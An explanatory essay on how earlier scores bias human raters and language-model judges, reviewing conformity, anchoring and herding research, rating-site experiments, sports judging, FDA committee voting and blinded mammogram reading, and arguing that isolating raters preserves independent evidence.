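# How earlier scores sway human raters and AI judges, and what isolating them prevents

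## Why independent ratings matter and how they stop being independent

A rating panel is a group of raters who each give a score or verdict on the same item. They may be judges marking a dive, reviewers grading a grant application, radiologists reading a mammogram or, more recently, language models grading the output of other language models. Organisers use several raters because each one makes mistakes, and unrelated mistakes partly cancel when the ratings are combined. If one reviewer marks too high and another too low, their average tends to be closer to the truth than a typical reviewer's score.

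Suppose each score equals the true value plus a random error with variance σ² (the error's average squared size). If the errors of k raters are unrelated, the error of their mean has variance σ²/k, so averaging three raters cuts the variance to a third. For yes-or-no verdicts, Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem shows that when voters are each better than chance and vote independently, the accuracy of the majority rises with the size of the panel and approaches certainty (Kohli, 2026, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*). Three independent raters who are each right 70% of the time produce a correct majority 78% of the time, and five do so 84% of the time.

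Both results depend on independence, and raters lose it easily. A prior score is one already given to the same item, either by another rater or by the same rater earlier. Score leakage is any route by which a prior score reaches a rater who has not yet committed to a judgement, such as a number left on a form or a colleague's remark. The new score then tends to move toward the old one, and the raters appear to agree more than their evidence warrants. Isolation means having each rater commit to a judgement before learning of any prior score. Researchers measure its effect by comparing blind rating, in which raters cannot see what others said, with informed rating of the same items, in which they can.

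### Language models as raters

A model judge is a language model that scores or compares outputs, a practice that researchers call LLM-as-a-judge. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, trace its appeal to open-ended answers. Older automatic measures count the words that an answer shares with a reference text, which says little about an essay or a piece of advice, and human graders are slow and expensive. ("Preference leakage" itself is a different thing from score leakage: it is a judge's favour for models related to it, typically because they learned from a close relative's output.)

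Most of these scores are used to compare models. In the benchmarks Arena-Hard (500 questions) and AlpacaEval 2.0 (805 questions), a judge reads two models' answers to each question and picks the better one. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) covers 49 studies. In 37 of them, the judge worked alone, scoring or comparing outputs. In another nine, it was part of a system of several models and gave feedback to the other parts. The remaining three used the judge's scores to train a model.

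Judges also filter data. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examines pipelines that rank examples by how reliable the judges' consensus seems and keep only the top-ranked ones. Judges' scores also serve as rewards in training. In the experiments in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), a small model wrote eight answers to each query, a judge scored them, and the training method pushed the model toward the answers that scored above the rest of their group. If all eight answers receive the same reward, the model learns nothing from them. A judge whose scores bunch together because each one drifts toward the previous one would therefore waste training data as well as misjudge individual answers.

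### Pressure and evidence

Conformity means moving one's stated judgement toward that of a group. Solomon Asch's classic demonstration, *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (1956), placed one unsuspecting student in a group of seven to nine and asked everyone to say aloud which of three lines matched a standard line in length. The others were accomplices. On 12 of the 18 trials, they all gave the same wrong answer, off by at least three quarters of an inch. The student sat next to last and heard nearly all of their answers before speaking.

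Across 123 students, 36.8% of the answers on those 12 trials were wrong. Students who wrote down their answers without knowing their neighbours' erred 0.7% of the time. Of the 123, 29 never gave way and six gave way every time. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) also varied the number of opponents. Students erred on 3.6% of trials against one opponent, 13.6% against two and 31.8% against three, and further opponents added little. When one partner answered truthfully, students made a quarter as many errors.

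The result has been replicated, though the effect is somewhat smaller. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, cite an average error rate of 25% over 44 earlier replications. In their own replication at the University of Bern, they found a rate of 33%, which fell to 25% when they paid subjects for correct answers. *Manufacturing Pessimism* objects to how textbooks present the result, since roughly two thirds of the answers under pressure stayed independent. That is a fair objection to a general claim about human nature, but someone who runs a panel still has a problem because they cannot tell which third of the answers moved.

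Some of the students who gave way told Asch they had concluded that they were wrong and the group was right. Others went along to avoid spoiling his results, or to hide what they thought was a defect in themselves. Deutsch and Gerard named these two kinds of motive in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*. Informational influence is accepting what another person says as evidence about reality. Normative influence is going along with what others expect, for instance to avoid ridicule or standing out.

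Deutsch and Gerard tried to separate the two motives by repeating Asch's task with 101 students, each of whom faced 24 misleading trials. Students who sat face to face with three accomplices made an average of 7.08 errors in the direction of the group. Those who sat behind partitions and answered by pressing buttons made 5.92. The average rose to 12.47 when anonymous students were promised theatre tickets if their group proved among the most accurate, apparently because they felt they owed something to the others. The split between the motives is rough, because most conditions had only 11 to 15 students and some students never understood that the buttons made them anonymous. Still, the group had considerable influence even on students behind partitions, which Deutsch and Gerard attributed to students treating the others' answers as information.

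On a panel, anonymity weakens normative influence, but raters can still treat earlier scores as evidence. Hiding those scores removes both influences.

Another of their variations comes close to isolation. Some students wrote their own answer on an unsigned sheet before they learned the group's answers. They could still switch afterwards, but their errors fell to 1.67 face to face and 1.37 behind partitions. When students wrote on an erasable pad, which left no trace of the first answer, errors behind partitions fell only to 3.90. Deutsch and Gerard argue that writing an answer creates its own pressure to stand by it, and that students who used the plain sheet may have felt that somebody could still read it.

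### A number from a wheel

An earlier score can also sway a rater when it carries no information and no group endorses it. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects to produce a number between 0 and 100. They asked subjects whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among subjects whose number was 10 and 45% among those whose number was 65, and paying subjects for accuracy did not shrink this gap.

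This is called anchoring. People start from a number, which can be one they produced themselves, and adjust too little. High-school students who had five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median answer of 2,250, while others who saw the same product in ascending order gave a median of 512. The correct answer is 40,320. Both groups probably multiplied the first few terms and extrapolated from there. A rater's own earlier score might act as an anchor in much the same way, so the definition of a prior score includes it.

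### Sensible raters who ignore what they know

Economists have shown that even careful, honest raters can herd, meaning that they follow earlier judgements in place of their own evidence. Herding can be rational, whereas conformity and anchoring look like weaknesses.

*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) explains this with three people, Ann, Bob and Carol, who decide in turn whether to adopt or reject something. At the start, adopting and rejecting are equally likely to be right. Each person has a private hint that is correct, say, 70% of the time, and sees the earlier decisions but not the hints behind them.

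Ann follows her hint and adopts. Bob can work out what her hint was. If his agrees, he adopts as well; if it disagrees, the two cancel and he tosses a coin. If both have adopted and Carol's hint is unfavourable, she still has reason to adopt. Ann's hint was certainly favourable and Bob's probably was, so together they outweigh hers, and by Bayes' rule adopting has about a 57% chance of being right. Carol would have adopted whatever her hint was, so the fourth person learns nothing new from her decision. That person therefore faces the same choice as Carol and also adopts, as does everyone after. This is called an information cascade, and even a hundred unanimous decisions in one contain no more evidence than the first two.

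If p is the accuracy of a single hint, the cascade settles on the right answer with probability

p(p + 1) / (2(1 − p + p²)).

At p = 0.7 this comes to about 75%, hardly better than one person deciding alone. If people could see each other's hints, later deciders would become almost certain of the truth. Order also matters. If the first person's hint is known to be even slightly better than everyone else's, Bob defers at once and every decision in the line depends on that one hint. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention an old safeguard from the Talmud, which says that the judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted from most junior to most senior.

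Real people follow others less readily than the model implies. Pooled data from 13 laboratory versions of this game suggest that players generally give their private hint too much weight, which hurts them but helps the players who come next. The model also depends on people having only a few options. When people can answer on a continuous scale, each answer usually still shifts a little with their private evidence, and a full cascade does not form. Many raters give scores on a scale, so they face a milder but still harmful form of the problem.

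### What three linked raters are worth

Suppose three raters have equally noisy private opinions. The first reports their own opinion unchanged. Each later rater reports half their own opinion plus half the average of the scores already shown. The true value is 6, and the private opinions are 9, 5 and 4, which happen to average 6.

| Rater | Private opinion | Scores already shown | Reported score | Weight of this opinion in the panel mean |
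|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9 | none | 9 | 0.625 |
| Second | 5 | 9 | 7 | 0.208 |
| Third | 4 | 9, 7 | 6 | 0.167 |

The panel now reports 7.33, which is further from the truth. Its scores also agree more closely, ranging from 6 to 9, whereas the opinions ranged from 4 to 9.

The weights in the last column hold for any three opinions. Write x₁, x₂ and x₃ for the opinions and s₁, s₂ and s₃ for the reported scores. Then:

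- s₁ = x₁
- s₂ = 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂
- s₃ = 0.375x₁ + 0.125x₂ + 0.5x₃

The first opinion appears in all three scores with a total weight of 1.875, so its weight in the panel mean is a third of that, or 0.625. If the opinions are independent, the variance of the panel mean is the sum of the squared weights, 0.625² + 0.208² + 0.167², or 0.46 of one rater's variance. With three isolated raters, it would be 0.33.

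The raters' agreement is more misleading than the lost accuracy. If the raters were isolated, the variance between their three scores would on average equal one rater's variance. Here it averages only 0.26 of that. An analyst who assumed the scores were independent and used their spread to estimate the panel's precision would put the variance of the mean at 0.26 / 3, or about 0.09. The true variance is 0.46, about five times as large.

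All three raters acted reasonably. The third rater's reported score has a variance of 0.41, far lower than that of the rater's private opinion. Looking at earlier scores made that rater more accurate but made the panel less accurate, which is the same conflict of interest that Carol faced.

### Copying and shared error

The effective number of raters expresses such losses in one figure: how many fully independent raters would carry as much information as the actual panel. In the example it is 1 / 0.46, or about 2.2 raters for the price of three. For a panel of k equally noisy raters whose errors have an average correlation r, the variance of the mean is σ²(1 + (k − 1)r) / k. Setting that equal to σ²/n and solving for n gives the effective number, a formula that Kohli takes from the survey statistician Leslie Kish:

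n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

Five raters with r = 0.5 are worth 5 / 3, or 1.67 independent ones. Fifty such raters are worth 1.96. However large the panel grows, it never gets past 1/r, which here is 2. (The three raters above need the direct comparison of variances because, after their averaging, their scores are no longer equally noisy.)

The r in the formula is the correlation of errors, so raters who agree because they are all right do not raise it. Errors become correlated in two ways. One is copying, in which a mistake in an early score passes into later ones, as the 9 did above. Isolating the raters prevents this. The other is shared error, which needs no contact between raters. Two radiologists in separate rooms can miss the same tumour because dense tissue hides it from both, and no rule about who sees whose report will prevent that.

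Model judges are especially prone to making the same errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* lists overlapping training data, similar later training and common evaluation templates among the likely reasons, and reports that judges from different companies were about as correlated as judges from the same one. Kohli's panel of nine models, none of which saw another's answers, was equivalent to about two independent votes. Comparing blind and informed ratings of the same items separates these shared causes from copying. Correlation between errors in the blind ratings cannot come from copying, and the increase when raters see each other's scores measures the effect of seeing them.

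## Comments on a news site given a random first vote

Readers of a news site usually see a comment's score before they vote on it. If comments with high scores collect more up-votes, later voters may be following the score, or the comments may be good. Records of past votes cannot easily separate these explanations, because both produce the same pattern.

In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) randomly assigned 101,281 comments on a news-aggregation site to receive one up-vote, one down-vote or no vote on posting, over five months. The added vote was a prior score that carried no information about the comment's quality. Because the three groups of comments were equally good on average, any systematic difference that appeared later had to come from that vote.

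A false up-vote made the next viewer 32% more likely to vote up, and it raised comments' final ratings by 25% on average. Aral gives the site's mean rating as 1.9 in *The Problem With Online Ratings* (MIT Sloan Management Review), so the average gain was only about half a point. But comments with a false up-vote were also 30% more likely than untouched ones to reach a score of 10.

Comments given a false down-vote ended with ratings close to those of untouched comments. People who saw the false vote were more likely than usual to vote down, but they were even more likely to vote up. Aral told MIT News that people are more sceptical of negative influence. Duncan Watts, who worked on the music experiment described below, suggested that the asymmetry would be easier to explain if the site's users were generally positive anyway.

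These corrections kept the average roughly right, but the people who made them were reacting to an earlier vote, so their votes were not independent either. Columbia Business School's *How Much Should We Trust Online Ratings* describes a model in which herding raters move toward the current average and compensating raters exaggerate to pull it to where they think it belongs. With either kind, the average eventually settles, but it may settle above or below the true one, so a stable rating is poor evidence of a correct one.

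### Changed votes or different voters

A comment's score can rise for several reasons. Suppose 1,000 people see a comment, 40 vote up and 10 vote down, for a score of 30. If an added vote only draws attention, so that 60 people vote in the same proportions, the score rises to 36. If 50 people vote as before but 45 of them vote up, it rises to 40. The second change could mean that the same people are voting differently or that more of the voters are people who usually vote up.

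Taylor, in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, recalls that the journal's reviewers pressed the team on this point. Because the team could observe the same users many times, and each user could vote up, vote down or abstain, it could measure turnout and the share of up-votes separately within groups of users. The team found little evidence that the added votes attracted different types of people, but the share of up-votes did change within some groups.

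Both kinds of false vote also brought in more voters, and because people on this site tended to vote up, the extra voters pushed scores higher. This probably helps explain why the false down-votes did so little harm. Aral writes that negative raters were becoming positive ones. Taylor more cautiously calls changed opinion "at least one significant component" of the effect. Even that may be a little strong, since people can go along with a score when they vote without being persuaded by it.

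Positive herding appeared on stories about politics, business, and culture and society, but not on those filed under economics, IT, fun and general news. The economist Matthew Jackson asked whether the difference comes from how subjective or how emotional a topic is, but the experiment was not designed to settle that. Voters were also quicker to upvote friends' comments than enemies' comments, whether the existing score was positive or poor, which looks more like loyalty than learning from other people's votes.

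### The same songs in eight separate worlds

The news-site experiment shows how one vote affects a comment, but not how much a whole ranking could vary. Salganik, Dodds and Watts had already tested that in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), using a website called Music Lab. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a site for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands. Participants chose songs to hear, rated each from one to five stars while listening, and could then download it for free.

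In the independent condition, participants saw only the names of bands and songs. In the social influence condition, they also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly divided this group into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting from zero. This let them watch the same market develop eight times, with similar people and identical songs.

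The independent condition served two purposes. A song's popularity there gave a measure of its quality, in the limited sense of how much such listeners liked it when they could not follow each other. It also showed how unequal and how variable the results would be without any influence. The researchers measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all songs have the same share of downloads and approaches 1 when a single song takes everything. If mᵢ is the share of song i and S is the number of songs, it equals

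G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |mᵢ − mⱼ| / 2S.

They measured unpredictability by averaging the difference in a song's share between every pair of worlds, then averaging over all songs. There was only one independent world, so they repeatedly split its participants into two random halves and compared the halves.

They ran the experiment twice. In the first version, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, they appeared in a single column, which in the social worlds ran from most to least downloaded. Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, give the values:

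| Version | Gini, counts hidden | Gini, counts shown | Unpredictability, counts hidden | Unpredictability, counts shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid in random order | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.005 | 0.008 |
| Column ordered by downloads | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.004 | 0.013 |

With 48 songs, the average share is about 2.1%. In the second version, a song's share typically differed by 1.3 percentage points from one social world to another, compared with 0.4 points between halves of the independent group. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest.

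Someone who saw only one of these worlds would have noticed strong agreement about which songs were good. That agreement was weak evidence of their quality, because equally large crowds in the other seven worlds had settled on different favourites. Real markets and panels run only once, so nobody can make this comparison for them.

However, the second version changed two things. Popular songs had visible counts and also sat at the top of the page, where people are more likely to click on anything. Krumme and colleagues reanalysed the data, splitting each participant's behaviour into two steps, choosing a song to hear and then deciding whether to download it. They concluded that the counts swayed which songs people chose to hear, but not whether they downloaded a song after listening.

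Their support for this is indirect. They found that a song's appeal before listening was unrelated to its chance of being downloaded afterwards, but the data they plot for this come from people who saw no counts. Their simulation, in which counts affect only which songs people choose to hear, is better support. It produced a Gini coefficient of 0.52 for the second version, very close to the real 0.51, but did less well on the first (0.40 against 0.35). If they are right, Music Lab is mostly evidence about what people choose to try, whereas the news-site experiment is about how people rate what they have read.

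In *Leading the Herd astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, Salganik and Watts inverted the true download counts so that the least popular songs seemed the most popular, and for most songs the false popularity became real.

### Reddit, rented films and a hotel in Rimini

Later experiments have mostly confirmed that early scores sway raters, but their results differ on how long the effect lasts and whether people correct false low scores.

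Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, added random votes in an experiment on 93,019 Reddit posts and 96,486 comments. They checked the scores four days later and subtracted their own votes. An up-vote raised the final score of posts by 11% on average but did not significantly raise the average for comments. A down-vote lowered the score of posts by 5% and comments by 37%, so Reddit users did not correct the false down-votes.

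One likely reason is that Reddit places posts with higher scores higher on the page, so an early up-vote brings more viewers, most of whom vote up if they vote at all. In a long thread, a down-vote can push a comment out of the 200 that Reddit displays by default, leaving few people to correct its score. The site that Muchnik and colleagues used ordered comments by time, so their result is better evidence that a visible score changes how people judge. Friends also did some of the correcting on that site, while Reddit has almost no friendships between users. The Reddit averages are somewhat fragile because a few very popular posts dominate them, while at least half of all posts finished with a score of 2 or less.

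All these votes and downloads were free. In *Culling the Herd*, Godinho de Matos, Ferreira and colleagues (2016) worked with a telecommunications company whose customers paid $1.30 to $5.20 to rent a film. For 24 weeks, the company showed films on a menu in order of how many "likes" they had recently received. In randomly chosen weeks, it swapped the like counts of some films, which also swapped their places on the menu. Moving a film up one place increased its weekly rentals by about 4%.

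False rankings had the opposite effect on likes. A film placed falsely high received 33% fewer new likes than a film that had earned that place, and one placed falsely low received 30% more. Swaps within the menu also reduced the number of likes per rental by about 16%. Customers apparently followed the ranking when they picked a film but not when they judged it, which fits Krumme and colleagues' account of Music Lab. Outside knowledge also weakened the effect of a swap on rentals, which was 84% smaller for the quarter of films with the most votes on the film database IMDb.

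Godinho de Matos and colleagues also report that film rentals returned to their expected level about four weeks after a swap, and they take this as a sign that crowds correct such errors. But the company restored the true counts at the end of each week of swaps, while the false votes on the news site stayed in place, so calling this a failure to replicate would overstate the result.

Earlier scores can sway even people who have paid for what they are rating. Cicognani, Figini and Magnani (2022), in *Social Influence Bias in Ratings*, tested guests who were checking out of a three-star hotel in Rimini. The manager handed out 400 flyers with links to a questionnaire, which came in three versions. One asked for a rating without giving any information about earlier ones. Another added that at least 17 previous guests had given the hotel a 5 out of 5, and the third added that at least 17 had given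 it a 3. Both statements were true.

Guests who read about the 5s gave higher ratings than guests who read nothing, and their probability of giving a 5 rose by about 32%. Reading about the 3s made no significant difference overall, but the experiment had only 67 usable answers and could easily have missed a moderate downward effect. First-time guests were more easily swayed than returning ones, and reading about the 3s did lower their ratings. The 5s also influenced people who had never written an online review more than they influenced regular reviewers. These groups were very small, but the first comparison, like the film results, suggests that people rely less on others' scores when they know more themselves.

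### What a hidden score does not fix

Hiding the score until someone has voted stops it from swaying that vote. It also limits the damage from fraud because, as Aral points out, deleting a fake review doesn't remove the honest ratings it has already influenced.

In 2013 Reddit began letting moderators hide comment scores for a set period after posting, to reduce bandwagon voting. Glenski and Weninger's data offer some support for hiding scores temporarily. Up-votes they added soon after a comment appeared slightly shifted the distribution of final scores, while those added an hour later had no significant effect. For posts, however, the delay made little difference.

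If a site hides its scores but still sorts by them, readers can roughly infer the scores from the order. The order also determines which items they see. Sorting at random would stop readers from inferring the scores, but it has a drawback. Glenski and Weninger describe an experiment by Lerman and Hogg in which random order gave the least biased ratings but showed people a lot of uninteresting material. There may be better compromises. *The Benefits of Social Influence in Optimized Cultural Markets* uses a model of Music Lab to prove that visible download counts increase expected downloads when the site ranks songs by their estimated performance, taking quality into account, instead of by raw popularity. Downloads are not the same as accurate ratings, but the result suggests that earlier choices can help people find things they will like.

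Hiding scores also does not affect who decides to rate. Ratings on Amazon tend to pile up at five stars. Hu, Pavlou and Zhang asked 66 students to rate a randomly chosen music CD, and most ratings fell in the middle, close to a bell curve. They concluded that Amazon's raters are unusually favourable because they chose to buy the product. When Aral asked, they said the students had not seen earlier ratings. The students therefore differed from Amazon's raters in two ways, so we cannot tell from the comparison how much of the pile-up comes from self-selection and how much from herding.

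The hotel experiment also reached people who do not normally write reviews. They gave the hotel an average of 4.59, against 4.63 from those who do, so the habit of reviewing made no detectable difference. But everyone in the sample had chosen the hotel, and most had stayed there before. Hiding earlier ratings from them would give a more accurate record of what they think, but the sample would still consist of people inclined to like the hotel.

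Biased ratings can still be useful to buyers. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, fitted a model to eBay data in which people are more likely to leave a rating when a purchase has taught them something about the seller. After 25 transactions, buyers in the model could identify a seller's type more than 95% of the time. Finding out what a typical person would think of an item is harder, and requires choosing the raters as well as hiding the scores.

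## Sports judges, drug advisers and mammogram readers with colleagues' verdicts hidden or shown

People who rate films and hotels choose what they rate, and few of them have any training in it. Sports federations, government agencies and hospitals appoint trained raters, who have to judge every performance, drug or image that comes to them. Their training might make them less easily swayed by each other's opinions, or it might make them more so, since a trained colleague is more likely to be right than a stranger on a website. Sports judging, drug regulation and breast screening have each used one procedure that shows colleagues' verdicts and another that hides them, so researchers have been able to compare the two.

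### Open feedback among sports judges

Judges in sports such as gymnastics, synchronised swimming and rope skipping have often worked with open feedback. They see or hear their colleagues' scores for each performance only after scoring it themselves, but before the next performance begins. This shows them how strict the other judges are, which can influence every score they give afterwards.

In *The impact of open feedback on conformity among judges in rope skipping*, Boen, Vanden Auweele and colleagues (2006) tested whether feedback on colleagues' scores pulls a panel's scores together. They randomly divided 27 certified judges into panels of up to five, and every panel rated the same 30 videotaped performances in two blocks of 15. Some panels had feedback in both blocks, some in neither, some only in the first and some only in the second. In the first block, panels with feedback agreed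 more closely than those without it. All the panels watched the same tapes, so differences between the performances cannot explain this.

The second block, in which judges no longer saw each other's scores, helped to identify why they had conformed. Judges who had conformed only to avoid standing out (normative influence) would no longer have a reason to, while those who had taken the others' scores as evidence (informational influence) should keep to the standard they had learned. In rope skipping, the extra agreement disappeared when the feedback stopped, so Boen and colleagues attributed it to normative influence.

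In an experiment with the same design, 23 certified Flemish judges of women's gymnastics rated 30 videotaped vaults. Feedback again brought their scores closer together, but this time the agreement lasted after the feedback stopped, which pointed to the other motive. Earlier research in synchronised swimming had also found lasting agreement.

The difference may be partly due to how hard a vault is to judge, since judges who aren't sure what they saw have good reason to treat colleagues' scores as information. Bučar Pajek, Čuk and colleagues (2013), in *Is the Quality of Judging in Women Artistic Gymnastics Equivalent*, note that an average vault takes less than five seconds and that judges have up to 22 possible faults to look for. At the 2011 European championships, judges' scores were least consistent on vault and floor.

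I would not lean hard on the contrast between the two sports, though.

The 23 judges sat in panels of up to five, which makes only about five panels spread over four combinations of feedback. Because judges on a panel influence each other, a single unusual panel could change the result. Lasting agreement is also an imperfect sign of informational influence, because a judge who becomes stricter just to fit in may stay strict afterwards to be consistent with their own earlier scores.

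These experiments also can't establish whether feedback made the scores better or worse because, as Bučar Pajek and colleagues point out, there is no gold standard for judging gymnastics. A judge who learns from the others' scores that she is unusually lenient may improve by moving toward them. But nobody can tell from the scores how much of a panel's agreement comes from watching the gymnast rather than from seeing each other's scores.

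In judo, judges learn a colleague's verdict more directly. The referee announces a score for the action they are all judging, and two other judges must publicly correct it if they disagree. In an experiment, 20 certified judges scored two sets of 11 video sequences, one with the referee's score and one without. When they knew the score, they departed from it at least 10% less often. The sequences were deliberately ambiguous, so the effect is probably smaller in clear cases.

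Gymnastics has since restricted feedback. Under the 2009 rules, judges cannot see each other's scores before or after giving their own, but they see the final execution score, which at major events is the average of the middle four of six scores. A judge can therefore still notice being stricter than the panel and adjust. At the 2011 championships, the correlations between pairs of judges were mostly above 0.8, so the panels were still fairly consistent with individual scores hidden. But Bučar Pajek and colleagues studied only competitions held under the new rules, so their figures do not show whether agreement fell.

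Even when scores are hidden, judges still have one reason to conform, because the sport expects close agreement within a panel. The main hypothesis of *Calibration and Conformity Bias in Gymnastics Judging*, a doctoral project that began in 2021, is that better calibration before a competition and changes in how the sport evaluates judges would reduce normative conformity.

### Drug advisers who voted in turn

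The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) consults committees of outside experts on its hardest decisions about new drugs and medical devices. At a meeting, which usually lasts a day, the manufacturer and the FDA present their evidence. The members ask questions, discuss the evidence, and then vote on issues such as whether a drug is safe. The votes do not bind the FDA, but it follows 81.8% of majority recommendations and 97.4% of unanimous ones, according to *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*. If members reached unanimity by copying each other, the FDA would therefore give their vote too much weight.

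Until 2007, members of FDA drug advisory committees voted in turn. The chair picked someone to announce a vote and explain it, then the others did the same in order around the table. The FDA worried that early voters were swaying later ones, so from August 2007 members pressed electronic buttons at the same time and gave their reasons only after the count.

*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* compares 1,091 votes from 563 meetings between 1999 and 2016. About 45% of votes were unanimous under the old procedure and 26% under the new one. The estimated fall is smaller, from 44.5% to 32.1%, after adjusting for product type, question wording and committee make-up.

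This does not show how many people were copying, because committee members read the same trial results and hear the same discussion, so they will often agree without any herding. In *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, Newham and Midjord (2019) tried to separate herding from this kind of agreement with a statistical model of how each expert votes. Their data, described in an earlier version of the paper, *Herd Behavior in FDA Committees* (2018), contain more than ten thousand individual votes from before and after the change.

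The model has two types of expert. "Expressive" experts rely on what they themselves make of the evidence, while "herd" experts also take account of the votes already cast. Both types want their vote to be correct, and both vote yes only if the probability that yes is the right answer exceeds some threshold, which is higher for more cautious experts. By Bayes' rule, a herd expert's odds in favour of yes are

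prior odds × strength of own evidence × strength of earlier votes.

An expressive expert leaves out the last term. Suppose yes and no start out equally likely, and an expert votes yes only if yes is at least 60% likely. If the expert's own evidence favours no by 2 to 1, the probability of yes is 33%, and an expressive expert votes no. If several colleagues have already voted yes, and their votes together favour yes by 4 to 1, a herd expert combines both to get odds of 2 to 1 for yes, or 67%, and votes yes. Newham and Midjord call this a herd vote.

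How strong the earlier votes are as evidence depends on how many of those voters were themselves herding. In one version of the model in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, herd experts allow for this correctly. In another, they are "naive" and treat every earlier vote, even a copied one, as if it reflected only that voter's own evidence.

Nobody can observe an expert's type or private evidence, so the estimates must come from patterns in the votes. When everyone votes at once, no vote can depend on another, so their agreement shows how often these experts agree without seeing each other's votes. If votes under the old sequential procedure agree more often than this and follow earlier votes, the model attributes the excess to herding. This is much like comparing blind and informed ratings, except that the two sets of votes here concern different drugs.

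Newham and Midjord estimate that about half of the experts were willing to vote against their own assessment, but that experts actually did so to follow colleagues in only 9% of votes under the old procedure, or about one vote per question on a committee of 11. The share is this low because a willing expert changes a vote only when enough colleagues have already voted the other way to outweigh the expert's own evidence. Temporary members herded more than standing members. The estimates also imply that simultaneous voting makes better use of what the experts know.

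### Did the vote change, or the discussion?

The 9% estimate assumes that the experts' private evidence was comparable before and after 2007. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* gives a reason to doubt this. When members voted in turn, someone who had stayed quiet all day could still learn what colleagues thought from their votes and explanations, but with everyone voting at once, members who want to know must ask during the discussion.

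Some changes in the transcripts fit this account. The share of questions that members addressed to a colleague by name rose from 8.0% to 9.9%, and speaking time became more equal. The researchers also measured how widely each discussion ranged. They used software that places words with similar meanings close together in a 100-dimensional space, then calculated how far each meeting's words spread out. The spread increased after 2007, and meetings with more spread were less likely to end in a unanimous vote. The researchers calculated that broader discussion accounts for 52.5% of the fall in unanimity. The remaining effect, which includes herding and all other factors, is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

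That last result does not rule out herding. The estimate is so imprecise that the remaining effect could be zero or as large as the whole fall. The spread of discussion also changed only modestly, growing by about 3% per dimension on average and shrinking slightly along the five main ones. Still, if narrower discussions caused part of the old unanimity, Newham and Midjord's model may count some of that unanimity as herding.

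Early speakers can influence a discussion even when nobody can see how the others vote. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* examined meetings of the FDA's panel on heart and circulatory devices from 1997 to 2005 in which someone dissented. Members whose seats made them speak later were more likely to be in the minority, whether the panel voted in turn or all at once. When the panel voted in turn, members who voted later were also more likely to be in the minority.

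The seating result is compatible with herding, even though people who copy a majority should rarely end up outside it, because early voters help decide what the majority is. Suppose three people vote in turn, and each privately is as likely to favour yes as no. The second and third each have a 50% chance of joining the majority so far, and otherwise vote as they think. If the first two disagree, there is no majority to join, so the third follows their own view. The first voter then ends up alone 12.5% of the time and the last 18.75% of the time. Without any copying, both figures would be 25%. The pattern under simultaneous voting suggests that some influence passes through the discussion.

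### Better recommendations, with caveats

*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* tests whether recommendations became more accurate by following 215 new drugs that a committee had recommended and the FDA had approved. It looks for drugs that later left the market because they were unsafe or ineffective, and for boxed warnings, the FDA's most serious safety label.

| What happened after approval | Committee voted in turn | Committee voted at once |
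|---|---|---|
| Drug left the market | 6 of 70 (8.6%) | 5 of 145 (3.4%) |
| Drug without a boxed warning later received one | 14 of 43 (32.6%) | 6 of 68 (8.8%) |
| Drug with a boxed warning later received a stronger one | 6 of 27 (22.2%) | 14 of 77 (18.2%) |

All three rates fell, even though the committees recommended a larger share of drugs after the change (72.1%) than before it (67.2%). But drugs approved earlier have had more time for problems to emerge. When the researchers allowed for this, only the fall in new boxed warnings was statistically clear.

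All committees changed procedure at the same time, so there is no comparison group that kept the old one. The FDA was also tightening its conflict-of-interest rules in those years, though the main results on votes and discussion held up when the researchers adjusted for this and when they looked only at the three years on either side of the change. Nobody can observe how a rejected drug would have performed, so we cannot tell from these data whether simultaneous voting led committees to reject more good drugs or fewer. On balance, the evidence favours the new procedure, but it is much weaker than evidence from a randomised experiment.

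Medical device panels began voting blind in 2010, according to FDAnews' *‘Blind’ PMA Panels More Likely to Give Thumbs Up, Analysis Finds* (2018), and the seating study found some simultaneous votes before 2006. A single cut-off in August 2007 may therefore put some device meetings in the wrong group, which would tend to make the two procedures look more alike than they are. This does not affect the drug outcomes in the table. FDAnews also reports that device panels voted yes more often after the change, but the FDA reworded its question at the same time.

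The procedure has few drawbacks. Committees are unanimous somewhat less often, and members no longer hear their colleagues' final explanations before voting. They can still exchange the same facts and arguments during the discussion.

### Second readers of mammograms

Breast screening is a firmer test of accuracy because doctors eventually learn which women had cancer. In the Dutch screening programme, two radiologists read each mammogram. The second knows the first's decision in non-blinded reading but not in blinded reading.

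*Blinded double reading yields a higher programme sensitivity than non-blinded double reading* reports on 87,487 mammograms taken in the south of the Netherlands between July 2009 and July 2011. The programme alternated between blinded and non-blinded reading every month. Assignment was close to random, because women had no obvious way to choose a procedure and both groups came from the same region and period.

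Mammogram readers caught 83% of cancers when colleagues' verdicts were hidden, against 76% when they were shown. For every 1,000 women screened, hiding the verdicts led to 0.9 more cancers being found and 0.6 fewer emerging between screening rounds. Readers also recalled 4.4 more women for further tests, so about 3.5 more had a false alarm.

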